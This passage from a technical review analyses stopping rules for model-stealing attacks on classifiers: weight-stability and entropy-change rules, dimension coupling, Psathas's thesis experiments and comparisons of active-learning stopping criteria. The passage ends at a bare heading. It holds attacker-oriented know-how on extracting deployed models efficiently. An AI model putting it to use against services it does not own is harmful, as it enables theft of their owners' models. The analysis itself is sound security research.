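Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the error and query count comparable to those of the main experiments. That is fair for Adult income and Wine, where the rule with $N=20$ stopped within eight queries of the benchmark. On Digits with $N=10$, the rule used 207 fewer queries (30%), but the error was 7.7 times the target of 0.001. It used fewer queries because it ended the attack earlier, when the surrogate was less accurate, not because it made the attack more efficient.

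On Digits, increasing the patience from $N=10$ to $N=20$ took ten more queries and reduced the error by only 5%. The steps stayed small even though the surrogate still had considerable room to improve.

An attacker who wanted an error of 0.001 would have done better with the $2d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ formula. It gives 884, 414, 193 and 180 queries for the four datasets, between 26% and 43% more than necessary. The largest excess is 184 queries, which would have cost less than 2 cents at Amazon's 2019 price. But the formula is a fit to experiments with truthful answers, so it doesn't guarantee the error.

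### Why the rule failed with dimension coupling

The stability rule did not work with the other algorithm, which *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) calls dimension coupling. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the algorithm's estimate changed greatly from one iteration to the next. This is probably because of how the algorithm builds its estimate.

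Dimension coupling splits a problem with $d$ features into $d-1$ two-dimensional problems. Take four features and a target with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The attacker can first find the relative weights of the first two features by binary search on a circle, which gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). They then treat this result as a single direction and find how to combine it with the third feature, which gives (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0). Adding the fourth feature in the same way gives the target weights.

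The estimate moved by 0.61 and then by 0.52, while its error fell from 0.77 to 0.52 to zero. The algorithm worked correctly, but it never produced a series of small steps for the rule to detect, and it had finished by the time the estimate was right.

Checking the weights after every query would cause the opposite problem. With 64 features and a final error of 0.001, each two-dimensional problem takes 20 queries, and the last nine move the estimate by less than 0.001 each. With $\tau = 0.001$ and $N=5$, the attacker would stop during the first of these problems, having learned nothing about 62 of the 64 weights.

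An attacker who uses dimension coupling has no need of the stability rule anyway, because Chen and colleagues prove how many queries are enough. If the target always answers truthfully, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ takes no more than

$$(d-1)\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{5\pi(d-1)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 64 features and an error of 0.001, that is 63 problems of 20 queries, or 1,260 in total. The version-space algorithm needed only 700 on Digits, but its attacker could not have known that 700 was enough. The extra 560 queries buy certainty for less than 6 cents. The algorithm also copes with a target that randomly gives wrong answers, though it then needs more queries.

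### Why a small step does not prove a small remaining distance

Netlib's *Stopping Criteria*, a guide to stopping iterative numerical methods, lists two separate reasons to stop: the error is small enough, or it has stopped falling or is falling too slowly. The stability rule doesn't measure the error, and a small step can mean a small or a large error, depending on how quickly the steps are shrinking.

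Let $S$ be the latest step, and suppose each step is at most $r$ times the one before, with $r$ below 1. The next step is then at most $rS$, the one after that at most $r^2S$, and so on. The distance left to travel cannot exceed the sum of all these steps:

$$rS + r^2S + r^3S + \dots = S\,\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

In binary search, the midpoint moves half as far with each query, so $r = 0.5$ and the distance left is at most $S$. With $r = 0.99$, the distance left can be as large as $99S$. An attacker who stops at a step of 0.001 would be within 0.001 of the final weights if $r = 0.5$, but might be 0.099 away if $r = 0.99$.

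This may explain why the rule did worst on Digits. In the version-space algorithm, the error shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-1/2d}$ per query, which is 0.962 for Wine's 13 features and 0.992 for the 64 features of Digits. If the steps shrink at the same rate, the distance left can be about 25 times the latest step for Wine and 127 times for Digits. That is a fivefold difference, and the measured errors with $N=10$ differ by a factor of 4.8. The match is only suggestive, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues may not have used the same $\tau$ for both datasets.

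An attacker could compensate by lowering $\tau$ as the number of features rises. To aim for an error of 0.001, they would set $\tau$ to about 0.00004 for Wine and 0.000008 for Digits. Real steps shrink less regularly than this calculation assumes, so some patience would still be useful.

Sometimes no value of $r$ below 1 works. If the $i$-th step has size $1/i$, for example, the thousandth step is only 0.001, but the next 1,718 steps add up to about 1, and the 4,671 after those add up to about another 1. The sum grows without limit, so a small step does not bound the distance left. Patience does not help either, because every step after the thousandth is smaller still.

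Steps shrink like this in a simple attack that Chandrasekaran and colleagues also describe, designed to work against targets that randomise their answers. The attacker queries random inputs, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1), and uses the direction of the average as the surrogate's weights. With 64 features and correct labels, query number $m$ moves the weights by roughly $10/m$, while the remaining error is roughly $10/\sqrt{m}$. The weights converge, but slowly, because the steps point in different directions and largely cancel. After 10,000 queries, the step is about 0.001 and the error is about 0.1, a hundred times larger.

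Even when the bound holds, it only limits the distance to the point the weights converge to, which may not be the target. If an attacker kept repeating the same query, the answer would be the same each time, so the weights would stop moving and the rule would end the attack with the error unchanged. The same can happen when the queries never test one particular direction, as in the long, thin version space described above. The rule works only if the queries would have exposed any large remaining error.

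### Why weights are a poor signal for neural networks

For halfspaces, the distance between weight vectors has a clear meaning. Two different vectors of length 1 always classify some inputs differently, and the share of all directions that they classify differently grows with the distance. Neither is true of neural networks, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same output.

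Suppose a small network has two hidden units, with incoming weights of 1 and 5 and outgoing weights of 2 and −1. Swapping the units gives incoming weights of 5 and 1 and outgoing weights of −1 and 2. This moves the weights by a distance of about 7, but the network computes the same function. A layer of 100 hidden units can be ordered in more than $10^{157}$ ways without changing the function. In networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

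A stability rule could therefore keep an attacker querying long after the surrogate's predictions had settled, particularly in attacks like ActiveThief, which retrain the surrogate from scratch each round. Starting from the same random weights makes a complete reordering less likely, but training on more answers can still produce quite different weights. A small change in weights can also alter many labels, so a low threshold wouldn't guarantee stable predictions.

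For deep networks, the attacker also lacks a proven query count like the one for dimension coupling. The algorithms for halfspaces work by narrowing down the set of possible models, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that analysing how a query changes this set is very complicated for deep networks. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) describes the theory of synthesised queries as much less developed than the theory of choosing queries from a pool, especially for infinite and nonlinear classes of models.

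Comparing the surrogate's predictions from round to round avoids the problem of equivalent weights, because reordering the hidden units does not change the predictions. But the attacker then needs a stop set, a collection of unlabelled inputs on which to compare predictions, and these inputs may not resemble those the target was built for.

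## Stopping when the surrogate's entropy stops falling

Like predicted labels, the surrogate's entropy avoids the problem of equivalent weights, and ActiveThief's uncertainty strategy already computes it in every round. In a 2022 bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Psathas used it as the basis of a stopping rule for ActiveThief.

### The rule and its ambiguities

Under the change rule, the attacker stops when $|s_{i-1} - s_i| \le \alpha$, where $s_i$ is the surrogate's entropy after round $i$. The idea is that answers are most informative while the surrogate is unsure. Once its entropy stops falling, the surrogate probably learns little from further answers.

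In the abstract, the attack halts "when an uncertainty threshold is reached", which suggests a different rule, based on the level of uncertainty rather than its change. The experiment varies α, so its results concern the change rule.

The equation also differs from the sentence introducing it, where Psathas writes that the algorithm stops if entropy "does not decrease sufficiently". If entropy rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the attack should stop according to that sentence, but it continues under the equation because the change of 0.20 is larger than any α in the experiment. Continuing seems sensible, since a large rise means the latest answers changed the surrogate a lot. But if entropy rises and then falls, the change is close to zero at the turning point, and the equation can end the attack there.

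More importantly, Psathas does not explain how to get one entropy value per round. The formula gives a value for each input, but a round involves a batch of chosen inputs and tens of thousands of others. The attacker could use the entropy of the most uncertain input, the average over the batch, or the average over all inputs not yet queried.

Zhu, Wang and Hovy (2008), in *Multi-Criteria-based Strategy to Stop Active Learning for Data Annotation*, show how much this choice can matter. They tested two level rules with the same entropy threshold of 0.01, one applied to the most uncertain remaining input and the other to the average over all remaining inputs. On a set of university web pages in four classes, the first rule stopped after labelling 27.11% of the pool and reached 91.0% accuracy, the same as with the whole pool labelled. The second stopped after 8.42% and reached 83.7% accuracy.

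Another problem is that the average over the remaining pool can fall even when the surrogate learns nothing. Suppose 10,000 inputs remain with an average entropy of 0.30, and the attacker queries the 1,000 most uncertain, which average 1.50. The other 9,000 average 0.17, so the average has dropped by 0.13 only because the most uncertain inputs have left the pool. For a similar reason, Pullar-Strecker and colleagues ended their experiments while 500 inputs remained, since a rule might otherwise be triggered by changes in the pool instead of the model. An attacker can avoid the problem by computing entropy on a fixed random sample that they never query.

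### A worked example

The table shows a hypothetical attack that makes 1,000 queries per round. The last column gives the value of the thesis's α that would end the attack at each point.

| Round | Queries so far | Entropy (nats) | Change | α that stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.20 | | |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 | |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.55 | 0.25 | |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.42 | 0.13 | |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
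| 6 | 6,000 | 0.335 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 7,000 | 0.326 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 0.322 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Making α twenty times smaller takes only 3,000 more queries here because the drops shrink quickly, most of them to about half the one before. If each drop were only 10% smaller than the last, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 would take about 15 more rounds, or 15,000 queries. The attacker does not know in advance how quickly the drops will shrink, so they cannot predict how many more queries a stricter α will take.

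### The experiment

Psathas tested the rule on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which each contain 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The target and surrogate were both two-layer convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across an image. The target learned from the training images, and the attacker used the same images, without labels, as the pool. In each round the attacker queried the images with the highest entropy.

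The experiment tested α values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with five runs for each. The results appear only as points in a graph, which shows general trends but not exact query counts. Runs with the same α gave similar results. A larger α ended the attack earlier, with slightly lower accuracy. At all four values, accuracy came fairly close to the full-data ceilings of 98.19% for MNIST and 62.52% for Fashion-MNIST. Psathas suggests an α between 0.01 and 0.05, where the attack made few queries and accuracy stayed near the ceiling.

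The Fashion-MNIST ceiling is uncertain. The project's poster, Psathas's *Adversarial Attacks Using Model Stealing*, gives the same advice on α but puts the ceiling at 66.52%. One of the two figures is probably a typo. If the poster is right, a surrogate that stopped at 62% was 4.5 points below the ceiling instead of half a point.

The close grouping of the runs shows that the rule was consistent on a given dataset, but also that a fixed budget would have worked about as well there, once someone knew the right number. A stopping rule is more useful than a budget only if it stops at suitably different points for different targets. The two datasets are a weak test of this because they have the same number of images, image size and number of classes. Psathas also did not compare the rule with a fixed budget or any other stopping rule.

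In another experiment in the thesis, Psathas varied the seed from 1,000 to 5,000 images, continued each attack to 10,000 queries, and found similar final accuracy for all seed sizes. A small seed is therefore the better choice, because the attacker needs two entropy values to apply the rule. With batches of 1,000, the earliest possible stopping point is 2,000 queries for a seed of 1,000 images and 6,000 queries for a seed of 5,000.

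### The low ceiling on Fashion-MNIST

A Fashion-MNIST accuracy of 62.52% is very low for this kind of network. *Half-Layered Neural Networks* (Alpaydin, 2025) used the true labels of both datasets to train a network with two convolutional layers and a linear model with no hidden layer. The paper that introduced the dataset, *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), lists results for single decision trees, which classify an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on its pixels. The table includes the most accurate of these trees on Fashion-MNIST.

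| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Psathas's surrogate, whole pool queried | 98.19% | 62.52% |
| Alpaydin's two-layer convolutional network | 98.85% | 90.32% |
| Alpaydin's linear model | 92.34% | 84.58% |
| Decision tree in *Fashion-MNIST* | 87.3% | 79.8% |

The MNIST ceiling is less than a percentage point below Alpaydin's result, but the Fashion-MNIST ceiling is almost 28 points below his result and 22 points below the linear model. Alpaydin's network is not unusually good on Fashion-MNIST. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) cites a range of 87.6% to 92.5% from the Fashion-MNIST website for convolutional networks of similar complexity.

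Either the surrogate's training went badly or the target's answers were poor, since other models learn far more from the same 60,000 images. Psathas reports neither the target's accuracy nor its agreement with the surrogate, so it is unclear which happened. If the target was also about 63% accurate, the surrogate could be an almost perfect copy of a bad classifier. If the target reached 90.32%, like Alpaydin's network, the two agreed on at most 72.2% of the test images, because the 27.8-point gap in accuracy can arise only where their labels differ. The lower target accuracy seems more likely, because the target and surrogate had the same general design and used the same optimizer, but that is a guess.

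The low accuracy ceiling weakens the evidence for the stopping rule. If poor training limits the surrogate, its accuracy may level off after relatively few queries, and almost any rule will stop the attack near the ceiling. With better training, the surrogate might keep improving for much longer, and the same α could end the attack well short of the accuracy the pool allows. Poor training can also make the entropy settle before the surrogate has learned much from the answers it has.

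MNIST is therefore the more convincing test, but it was also the easiest image target for ActiveThief. So the thesis offers no clear evidence that the rule works on a hard target with a well-trained surrogate.

### Would the same α work in a real attack?

Oliynyk and colleagues group attacks by the data they use: data from the same distribution as the target's training set, other data from the same subject area, unrelated data, or no real data. They regard the attacker's knowledge as a major factor in an attack's strength. The attacker in the thesis has the best possible pool, the target's own training images. The target has already learned the labels of these images, so it probably classifies them more accurately than it would new images. The pool also closely resembles the test set, so a surrogate that grows more certain on the pool is probably improving on the test set too.

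An attacker who steals a digit classifier with general photographs has neither advantage. The surrogate's entropy might then stay high because the target's labels for photographs follow no easily learned pattern. Suitable data may also be scarce, and Psathas warns that an attacker with few real images might never meet the stopping condition.

The recommended range for α also depends on information that an attacker may lack. Psathas compared the four values by accuracy on 10,000 labelled test images. An attacker without such labels would have to assume that a range chosen on two datasets also suits their target. The upper end of the range is five times the lower end. In the worked example, the two ends lead to stopping points only 1,000 queries apart, but the difference was about 15,000 when the drops in entropy shrank slowly.

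The stopping round also depends on the base of the logarithm in the entropy formula, which Psathas does not specify in the thesis. Entropy and its changes are 1.44 times as large in base 2 as in nats. Switching to base 2 in the worked example would leave the surrogate and its predictions unchanged, but α = 0.01 would end the attack after round 8 instead of round 7, and α = 0.005 would not have ended it by round 8.

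A suitable α depends on the number of classes, just as a suitable threshold on the entropy itself does. A change of 0.05 nats is about 7% of the maximum entropy with two classes but only 0.7% with 1,000. Both of Psathas's datasets have ten classes, so the experiment could not show this effect.

Dividing the entropy by its maximum, $\ln k$ for $k$ classes, corrects for both the logarithm's base and the number of classes and requires no extra queries. The attacker could instead compare the latest drop in entropy with the total drop since the first round. In the worked example, stopping when the latest drop is at most 5% of the total would end the attack after round 6, whatever the base. Neither correction determines which fraction to choose, and no experiment has tested either for model stealing.

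### Better estimates of uncertainty

The entropy rule relies on the surrogate's probabilities, which are often too extreme. *Stopping Criteria for Active Learning of Named Entity Recognition* (Laws and Schütze, 2008) used a classifier that labelled words in news articles as names of people, places and so on. For one group of 256 words that it labelled as countries, cities and similar places, its average probability was 98.9%, but only 87.5% of the labels were correct. Such errors are especially harmful to level rules, which stop when an estimate reaches a set value. The classifier's estimate of its own F-score, which penalises both missed and false names, reached 80% when the true score was only 73%.

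A rule based on the change in entropy tolerates a constant error in the entropy, but it fails if the surrogate's overconfidence changes. If the surrogate becomes more certain without becoming more accurate, its entropy keeps falling and the attack goes on too long. If the entropy is already close to zero after a few rounds, it can barely fall further, and the rule ends the attack whether or not the surrogate has learned much.

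Accurate probabilities would not solve everything, because entropy combines two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the attacker trains $M$ surrogates on the same answers. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities from surrogate $m$ and $\bar p$ their average. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + D,$$

where $D$ is zero if all the surrogates give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. Take an input with two possible classes. If two surrogates both give (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is 0.69 nats and $D$ is zero. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the total is still 0.69 nats, but now all of it is $D$. In the first case the input may be ambiguous, and more answers may never make the surrogates certain. In the second, one query would show which surrogate matches the target. $D$ is therefore a better guide to whether more queries would help, but an attacker with only one surrogate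 cannot measure it.

In practice, $D$ can be very small. Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023), in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, compared five ways of obtaining several predictions for each input:

- A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for some of its weights and draws new ones for each prediction.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen units during each prediction.
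- Concrete dropout does the same but learns how often to switch units off.
- A deep ensemble combines several networks of the same design, here six that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers.
- A heterogeneous ensemble combines networks of different designs, again six.

Pape and colleagues wanted to raise agreement with the target, not to decide when to stop. For both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they trained the target on half of the training images, and the attacker queried it with the other half. The heterogeneous ensemble did best on CIFAR-10, but it beat the better of two single networks by only 1.78 points for a small target, 1.11 for a medium one and 0.37 for a large one. The Bayesian network did worse than a single network of the same design against all three CIFAR-10 targets.

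To explain the small gains, Pape and colleagues measured how much the predictions for each input varied. For the Bayesian network and Monte Carlo dropout, the variance rose early in training and then fell below 0.002. Concrete dropout's variance did not exceed that level either. Each of these methods therefore produced nearly identical predictions for a given input, so averaging them could correct few mistakes. The heterogeneous ensemble's variance stayed clearly higher, probably because its members differed in design and earlier training.

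These measurements track repeated training passes over a fixed set of answers, so they don't show how the variance changes as the attacker makes more queries. But if the variance ended below 0.002 in every round, it could never change by more than 0.002 between rounds. A stopping rule based on this variance would then have very little change to detect, and the surrogates' combined entropy would be almost the same as a single surrogate's. Better uncertainty estimates therefore seem unlikely to help much for the three methods that vary the weights or units of one network. All five methods also took much longer to train, and an attacker would have to spend that extra time in every round.

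Networks of different designs are more promising. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) trained five of them and chose queries by the entropy of either their average prediction or their votes. Vote entropy counts only the predicted labels, so overconfidence has no direct effect on it. It is zero when all five networks vote for the same class and 0.50 nats when one disagrees. An attacker could average vote entropy over a fixed set of inputs after every round and stop when it levels off.

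Jindal and colleagues did not test a stopping rule of this kind. They used a fixed budget of 30,000 queries and ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, choosing queries by the ensemble members' votes gave the ensemble 83.82% agreement with the target model, compared with 75.26% for ActiveThief's entropy strategy. But the best single member reached 87.12%, so some of the gain may have come from stronger networks rather than better query selection. Some members also became less accurate as the number of queries rose, so a stopping rule that tracked only one of them could have ended the attack during a temporary drop in accuracy.

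Disagreement among surrogates may also never disappear. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, found that surrogates with similar agreement with the target could still differ substantially in other ways, including fairness towards different groups. Several surrogates can fit the target's answers well and still give conflicting predictions for some inputs, so an attacker who waited for them all to agree might query the entire pool. Stopping when their disagreement stops falling would be safer, though the attacker would again have to choose an α.

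### Waiting longer and averaging

The entropy rule can end an attack after a single round in which the entropy barely changes. In the worked example, suppose the entropy after round 4 were 0.546 instead of 0.42, with all other values unchanged. The entropy would change by only 0.004 in that round, so the rule would end the attack at 4,000 queries for all four values of α, even though the next round would have lowered the entropy by 0.186.

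Two simple changes would prevent this. The attacker could wait for two quiet rounds in a row, or average the last three entropies and apply α to the change in that average. With a three-round average, the change is

$$\frac{|s_i - s_{i-3}|}{3},$$

so a pause in one round has less influence. The table shows when each version stops with α = 0.05.

| Rule | Original example | Example with a pause |
|---|---|---|
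| One quiet round | 6,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
| Two quiet rounds in a row | 7,000 queries | 7,000 queries |
| Change in a three-round average | 7,000 queries | 8,000 queries |

Each repair requires 1,000 extra queries when there is no pause. Waiting for $N$ quiet rounds adds at least $N-1$ batches. In the attacks by Chandrasekaran and colleagues on linear classifiers, five more quiet rounds took only five or six more queries. With batches of 1,000, five more rounds would take 5,000 queries, a twelfth of the pool in the thesis.

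Waiting another round takes fewer queries when batches are smaller, but the attacker then has to lower α too. With 100 queries per round, the fall from 1.20 to 0.80 in the worked example would come in ten steps of about 0.04. An α of 0.05 would end the attack after the first step, at 1,100 queries. The attacker would also have to retrain the surrogate ten times as often.

Laws and Schütze tested averaging on a very similar rule long before the thesis. They measured the uncertainty of the latest input chosen for labelling, but found it too noisy to use directly. Instead, they took the median of the last 100 values and stopped when it was barely changing. They also required the latest uncertainty value to be the lowest so far, which prevents a stop just after a rise in uncertainty.

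Using entropy, their rule stopped after 4,572 labels on average, from a pool of 30,000 words. The classifier's F-score had peaked at about 3,460 labels, so the rule used about a third more labels than necessary, but it left 85% of the pool unlabelled. The score when it stopped was about one point below its peak and one point above the score with the whole pool. Model stealing usually involves larger batches, which make such a long window impractical. With 1,000 queries per round, the 60,000 images in the thesis would run out after 60 rounds, before the attacker had collected 100 values. Averaging also doesn't make the rule reliable on every task. A version of it often failed to stop in the tests by Pullar-Strecker and colleagues.

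Waiting and averaging help with brief pauses, but not with a signal that settles while the surrogate is still improving. Many small drops can also add up to a large one, as with the weights of a linear classifier. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second condition to their entropy rules. When the entropy fell below the threshold, they checked whether the last two models predicted different labels for any remaining input. If so, they lowered the threshold and continued.

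On the university web pages, this check moved the stopping point of the pool-average rule from 8.42% of the pool to 31.53% and raised accuracy from 83.7% to 91.2%. Across all six datasets, the average share of the pool labelled rose from 30.14% to 37.03%, and average accuracy rose from 87.6% to 89.2%. For a pool of 60,000 images, the same increase in labelling would mean about 4,100 more queries. The check itself requires no queries, because the attacker already has both surrogates and all the inputs.

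## Thirteen stopping rules compared on ordinary labelling tasks

Researchers have used several signals besides entropy to decide when to stop active learning. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared thirteen stopping rules on the same nine datasets, with three kinds of classifier. Rules that compare successive predictions did better than rules that measure uncertainty. In the main tests, the rule most similar to Psathas's entropy rule usually failed to stop at all.

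Pullar-Strecker and colleagues took labels from the datasets rather than from a target model, so their experiments involved no model stealing. The tasks include sorting web pages, spotting spam and identifying the copyists of a medieval manuscript. The researchers held out half of each dataset for testing, which left pools of about 1,600 to 29,000 inputs. They started from about ten labels, added ten more per round, and repeated each experiment on 30 random splits. The classifiers were a linear support vector machine (SVM), a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer. A linear SVM separates classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

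The rules carry over to model stealing because they need only the classifier, the unlabelled inputs and the answers so far, all of which an attacker has. The numerical results carry over less well. ActiveThief adds one or two thousand answers per round, so an attacker using it checks the rule about ten times, compared with a hundred to nearly 3,000 times in this study, and the surrogate changes more between checks. The study also drew the pool and test set from the same source, which many attackers cannot do. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues left out datasets on which the classifier stayed inaccurate even with plenty of labels, but an attacker may well face a target that is hard to copy.

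### Waiting for low uncertainty

Write $U$ for the inputs not yet queried, $H(x)$ for the entropy of the classifier's probabilities on input $x$, and $p_1(x)$ for the largest of those probabilities. Zhu, Wang and Hovy (2008), in *Learning a Stopping Criterion for Active Learning for Word Sense Disambiguation*, tested two level rules that stop when

$$\max_{x \in U} H(x) \le \tau \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U}\bigl(1 - p_1(x)\bigr) \le \tau.$$

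The first is the maximum-entropy rule. With two classes and τ = 0.01 nats, querying stops only when the classifier assigns its predicted label a probability of at least about 99.87% for every remaining input, so a single ambiguous input can prolong it.

The second is the expected-error rule, which averages the classifier's estimated chance of being wrong over the remaining inputs. With τ = 0.01, it stops when this average is at most 1%. On a set of university web pages, it stopped after 10.9% of the pool, when the classifier mislabelled 8.5% of the test pages. On 302 ambiguous nouns, where the task was to pick the intended meaning, the actual error was 13.2%. The remaining inputs are easier than the test inputs because the learner has already queried the hardest, but overconfidence probably explains much of the gap between estimated and actual error.

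The expected-error rule may therefore stop only if the surrogate is overconfident. In ActiveThief's CIFAR-10 attack, the surrogate agreed with the target on at most 84.99% of test images. If its probabilities were well calibrated, its expected error on such images would be near 15% and might never reach the 1% threshold.

Two other rules in the comparison also stop when uncertainty is low. The overall-uncertainty rule is the pool-average rule described earlier, and the maximum-confidence rule uses only the inputs just chosen for labelling. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues adapted the maximum-confidence rule to batches by using the least uncertain input in each batch. One confident prediction in a batch of ten is then enough to stop, which may be why this rule stopped much more often than maximum entropy.

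Another rule stops the learner when the classifier correctly predicts at least 90% of the labels in the latest batch before training on them. An attacker could use this rule without extra queries. With batches of ten, however, the result is very noisy. A classifier that is right on 70% of the selected inputs has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, and an 80% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. Batches of 1,000 would remove most of this noise. But the learner picks inputs that are difficult for the classifier, so a good surrogate might still never reach 90%.

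### Waiting for uncertainty to level off

The rule by Laws and Schütze, described earlier, waits for the median of recent uncertainty values to level off. If $s_i$ is the uncertainty in round $i$ and the window covers $k$ values, the change in the median is

$$g_i = \mathrm{median}(s_{i-k+1}, \dots, s_i) - \mathrm{median}(s_{i-k}, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

The rule requires both a new lowest value of $s_i$ and a $g_i$ between −0.00005 and zero, excluding zero. The median must therefore still be falling, but only very slightly.

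This rule, which Pullar-Strecker and colleagues call uncertainty convergence, is the one most similar to Psathas's entropy-change rule. It stopped in only 22% of the SVM tests, probably partly because Pullar-Strecker's team used a window of ten values, whereas Laws and Schütze had used 100. The values near the median lie further apart in a short window, so from one round to the next the median may stay exactly the same or jump by more than 0.00005, and the rule stops in neither case.

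*A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker, 2014; first presented in 2009) tested the same rule with the original window and found that it stopped too early instead. When labelling protein names in biomedical text, it stopped after an average of 2,360 labels with an F-score of 76.47, compared with 90.28 for the whole pool. So the rule can stop far too early or not at all, depending on the task and on details such as the window.

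Psathas recommends an α of 0.01 to 0.05, which is 200 to 1,000 times as large as Laws and Schütze's threshold. Such a loose condition is more likely to stop too early than not at all, so the 22% does not mean that Psathas's rule would usually fail to stop.

Laws and Schütze applied the same test to the classifier's estimate of its own F-score. The estimate is overconfident, but a levelling-off rule depends only on the estimate flattening at the right time. In the SVM tests, this performance-convergence rule stopped in 75% of runs, usually later than necessary.

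### Comparing successive predictions

The classification-change rule ignores probabilities and compares labels. If $f_i$ is the classifier after round $i$, it stops when

$$f_i(x) = f_{i-1}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in U.$$

In the earlier tests by Zhu and colleagues on six text datasets, this rule alone used an average of 32.62% of the pool and reached 88.7% accuracy, one percentage point below the accuracy from labelling the whole pool.

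The condition is strict, since one input that keeps switching labels prevents a stop. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues made it easier to meet by computing their signals on a sample of 1,000 unlabelled inputs. If 0.1% of the pool changes label, a random sample of that size misses every change 37% of the time. An attacker who added 1,000 answers per round instead of ten, and checked all 60,000 inputs of a larger pool, would wait much longer for a round without any change.

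Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker's rule, stabilising predictions, allows a few changes. It compares the labels that successive classifiers assign to a stop set of 2,000 inputs. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker first tried the plain percentage of matching labels, but found that the right cut-off varied between datasets because some matches occur by chance. They used Cohen's kappa instead:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_c P_1(c)\,P_2(c).$$

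$A_o$ is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers agree, and $P_1(c)$ and $P_2(c)$ are the shares of inputs that each assigns to class $c$. $A_e$ is the agreement expected if the two classifiers assigned labels independently at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The rule averages kappa over the last three pairs of successive classifiers and stops when the average reaches 0.99.

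Rearranging the formula shows how many changed labels the rule tolerates. Kappa is at least 0.99 when

$$1 - A_o \le 0.01\,(1 - A_e).$$

With two equally common classes, $A_e$ is 0.5, so two classifiers may differ on at most 10 of the 2,000 inputs. With ten equally common classes, the limit is 18. If one of two classes covers 95% of inputs, $A_e$ is 0.905 and the limit is one input. Plain agreement would be a poor guide here, because two unrelated classifiers with those class shares would agree on 90.5% of inputs.

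Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker tested the rule with SVMs on spam, news, web pages and biomedical names. The averages over eleven tasks were:

| Rule | Labels used | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising predictions | 2,152 | 81.70 |
| Uncertainty convergence | 2,301 | 78.45 |
| Accuracy on latest answers, plus classification change | 6,655 | 82.27 |
| Whole pool labelled | 28,509 | 81.27 |

The stabilising predictions rule used less than 8% of the pool's labels, and its average F-score was slightly higher than that from training on the whole pool. It scored lower on some tasks, though. On DNA names, it stopped after 4,020 of 67,220 labels and scored 1.91 points below training on the whole pool.

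### How often the rules stopped

The table gives the SVM results of Pullar-Strecker and colleagues. The correlation column shows how closely each signal followed the classifier's accuracy, with 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

| Rule | Tests in which it stopped | Correlation with accuracy | When it tended to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising predictions | 100% | 0.85 | Near the plateau |
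| Classification change | 100% | 0.73 | Near the plateau |
| Overall uncertainty | 83% | 0.69 | Late |
| Expected error | 83% | 0.69 | Late |
| Performance convergence | 75% | 0.69 | Late |
| Contradictory information | 100% | 0.08 | Early |
| Variance of uncertainty | 100% | 0.27 | Early |
| Variance with a minimum drop | 89% | 0.27 | Early |
| Clustering | 100% | 0.17 | Early |
| Accuracy on latest answers | 89% | 0.53 | Inconsistently |
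| Maximum confidence | 68% | 0.55 | Inconsistently |
| Uncertainty convergence | 22% | 0.50 | Inconsistently |
| Maximum entropy | 11% | 0.47 | Inconsistently |

The paper's text says that six rules stopped in every test, but the published table lists only five. The clustering rule groups the unlabelled inputs by similarity and tracks how closely the groups match the classifier's labels. It stopped in 100% of its tests, but these covered only the three datasets with two classes because the rule cannot handle more.

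The contradictory-information rule and the variance rules stopped every time, but usually while accuracy was still rising quickly. The contradictory-information rule tracks how confident the classifier was in the predictions that new labels proved wrong, and stops when that confidence falls three times in a row. The variance rules stop when the classifier's uncertainty becomes more uniform across the pool for two rounds in a row. Such short runs often happen by chance, and a rule that checks for them hundreds of times will soon detect one.

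Maximum entropy had the opposite problem and never stopped on eight of the nine datasets. Its 11% came entirely from the other one. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues had already chosen the loosest threshold suggested by the rule's inventors, because the rule often failed to stop with stricter ones.

The correlations are a weaker guide to when to stop than they seem. Accuracy rises most in the early rounds, so a signal that follows that rise can correlate well with accuracy even if it barely responds to the plateau. Classification change and overall uncertainty have similar correlations, 0.73 and 0.69, yet one always stopped near the plateau and the other stopped late or never. Their stopping conditions probably explain the difference. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues likewise conclude that many of the signals are useful but the conditions are less reliable.

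### Different results with neural networks

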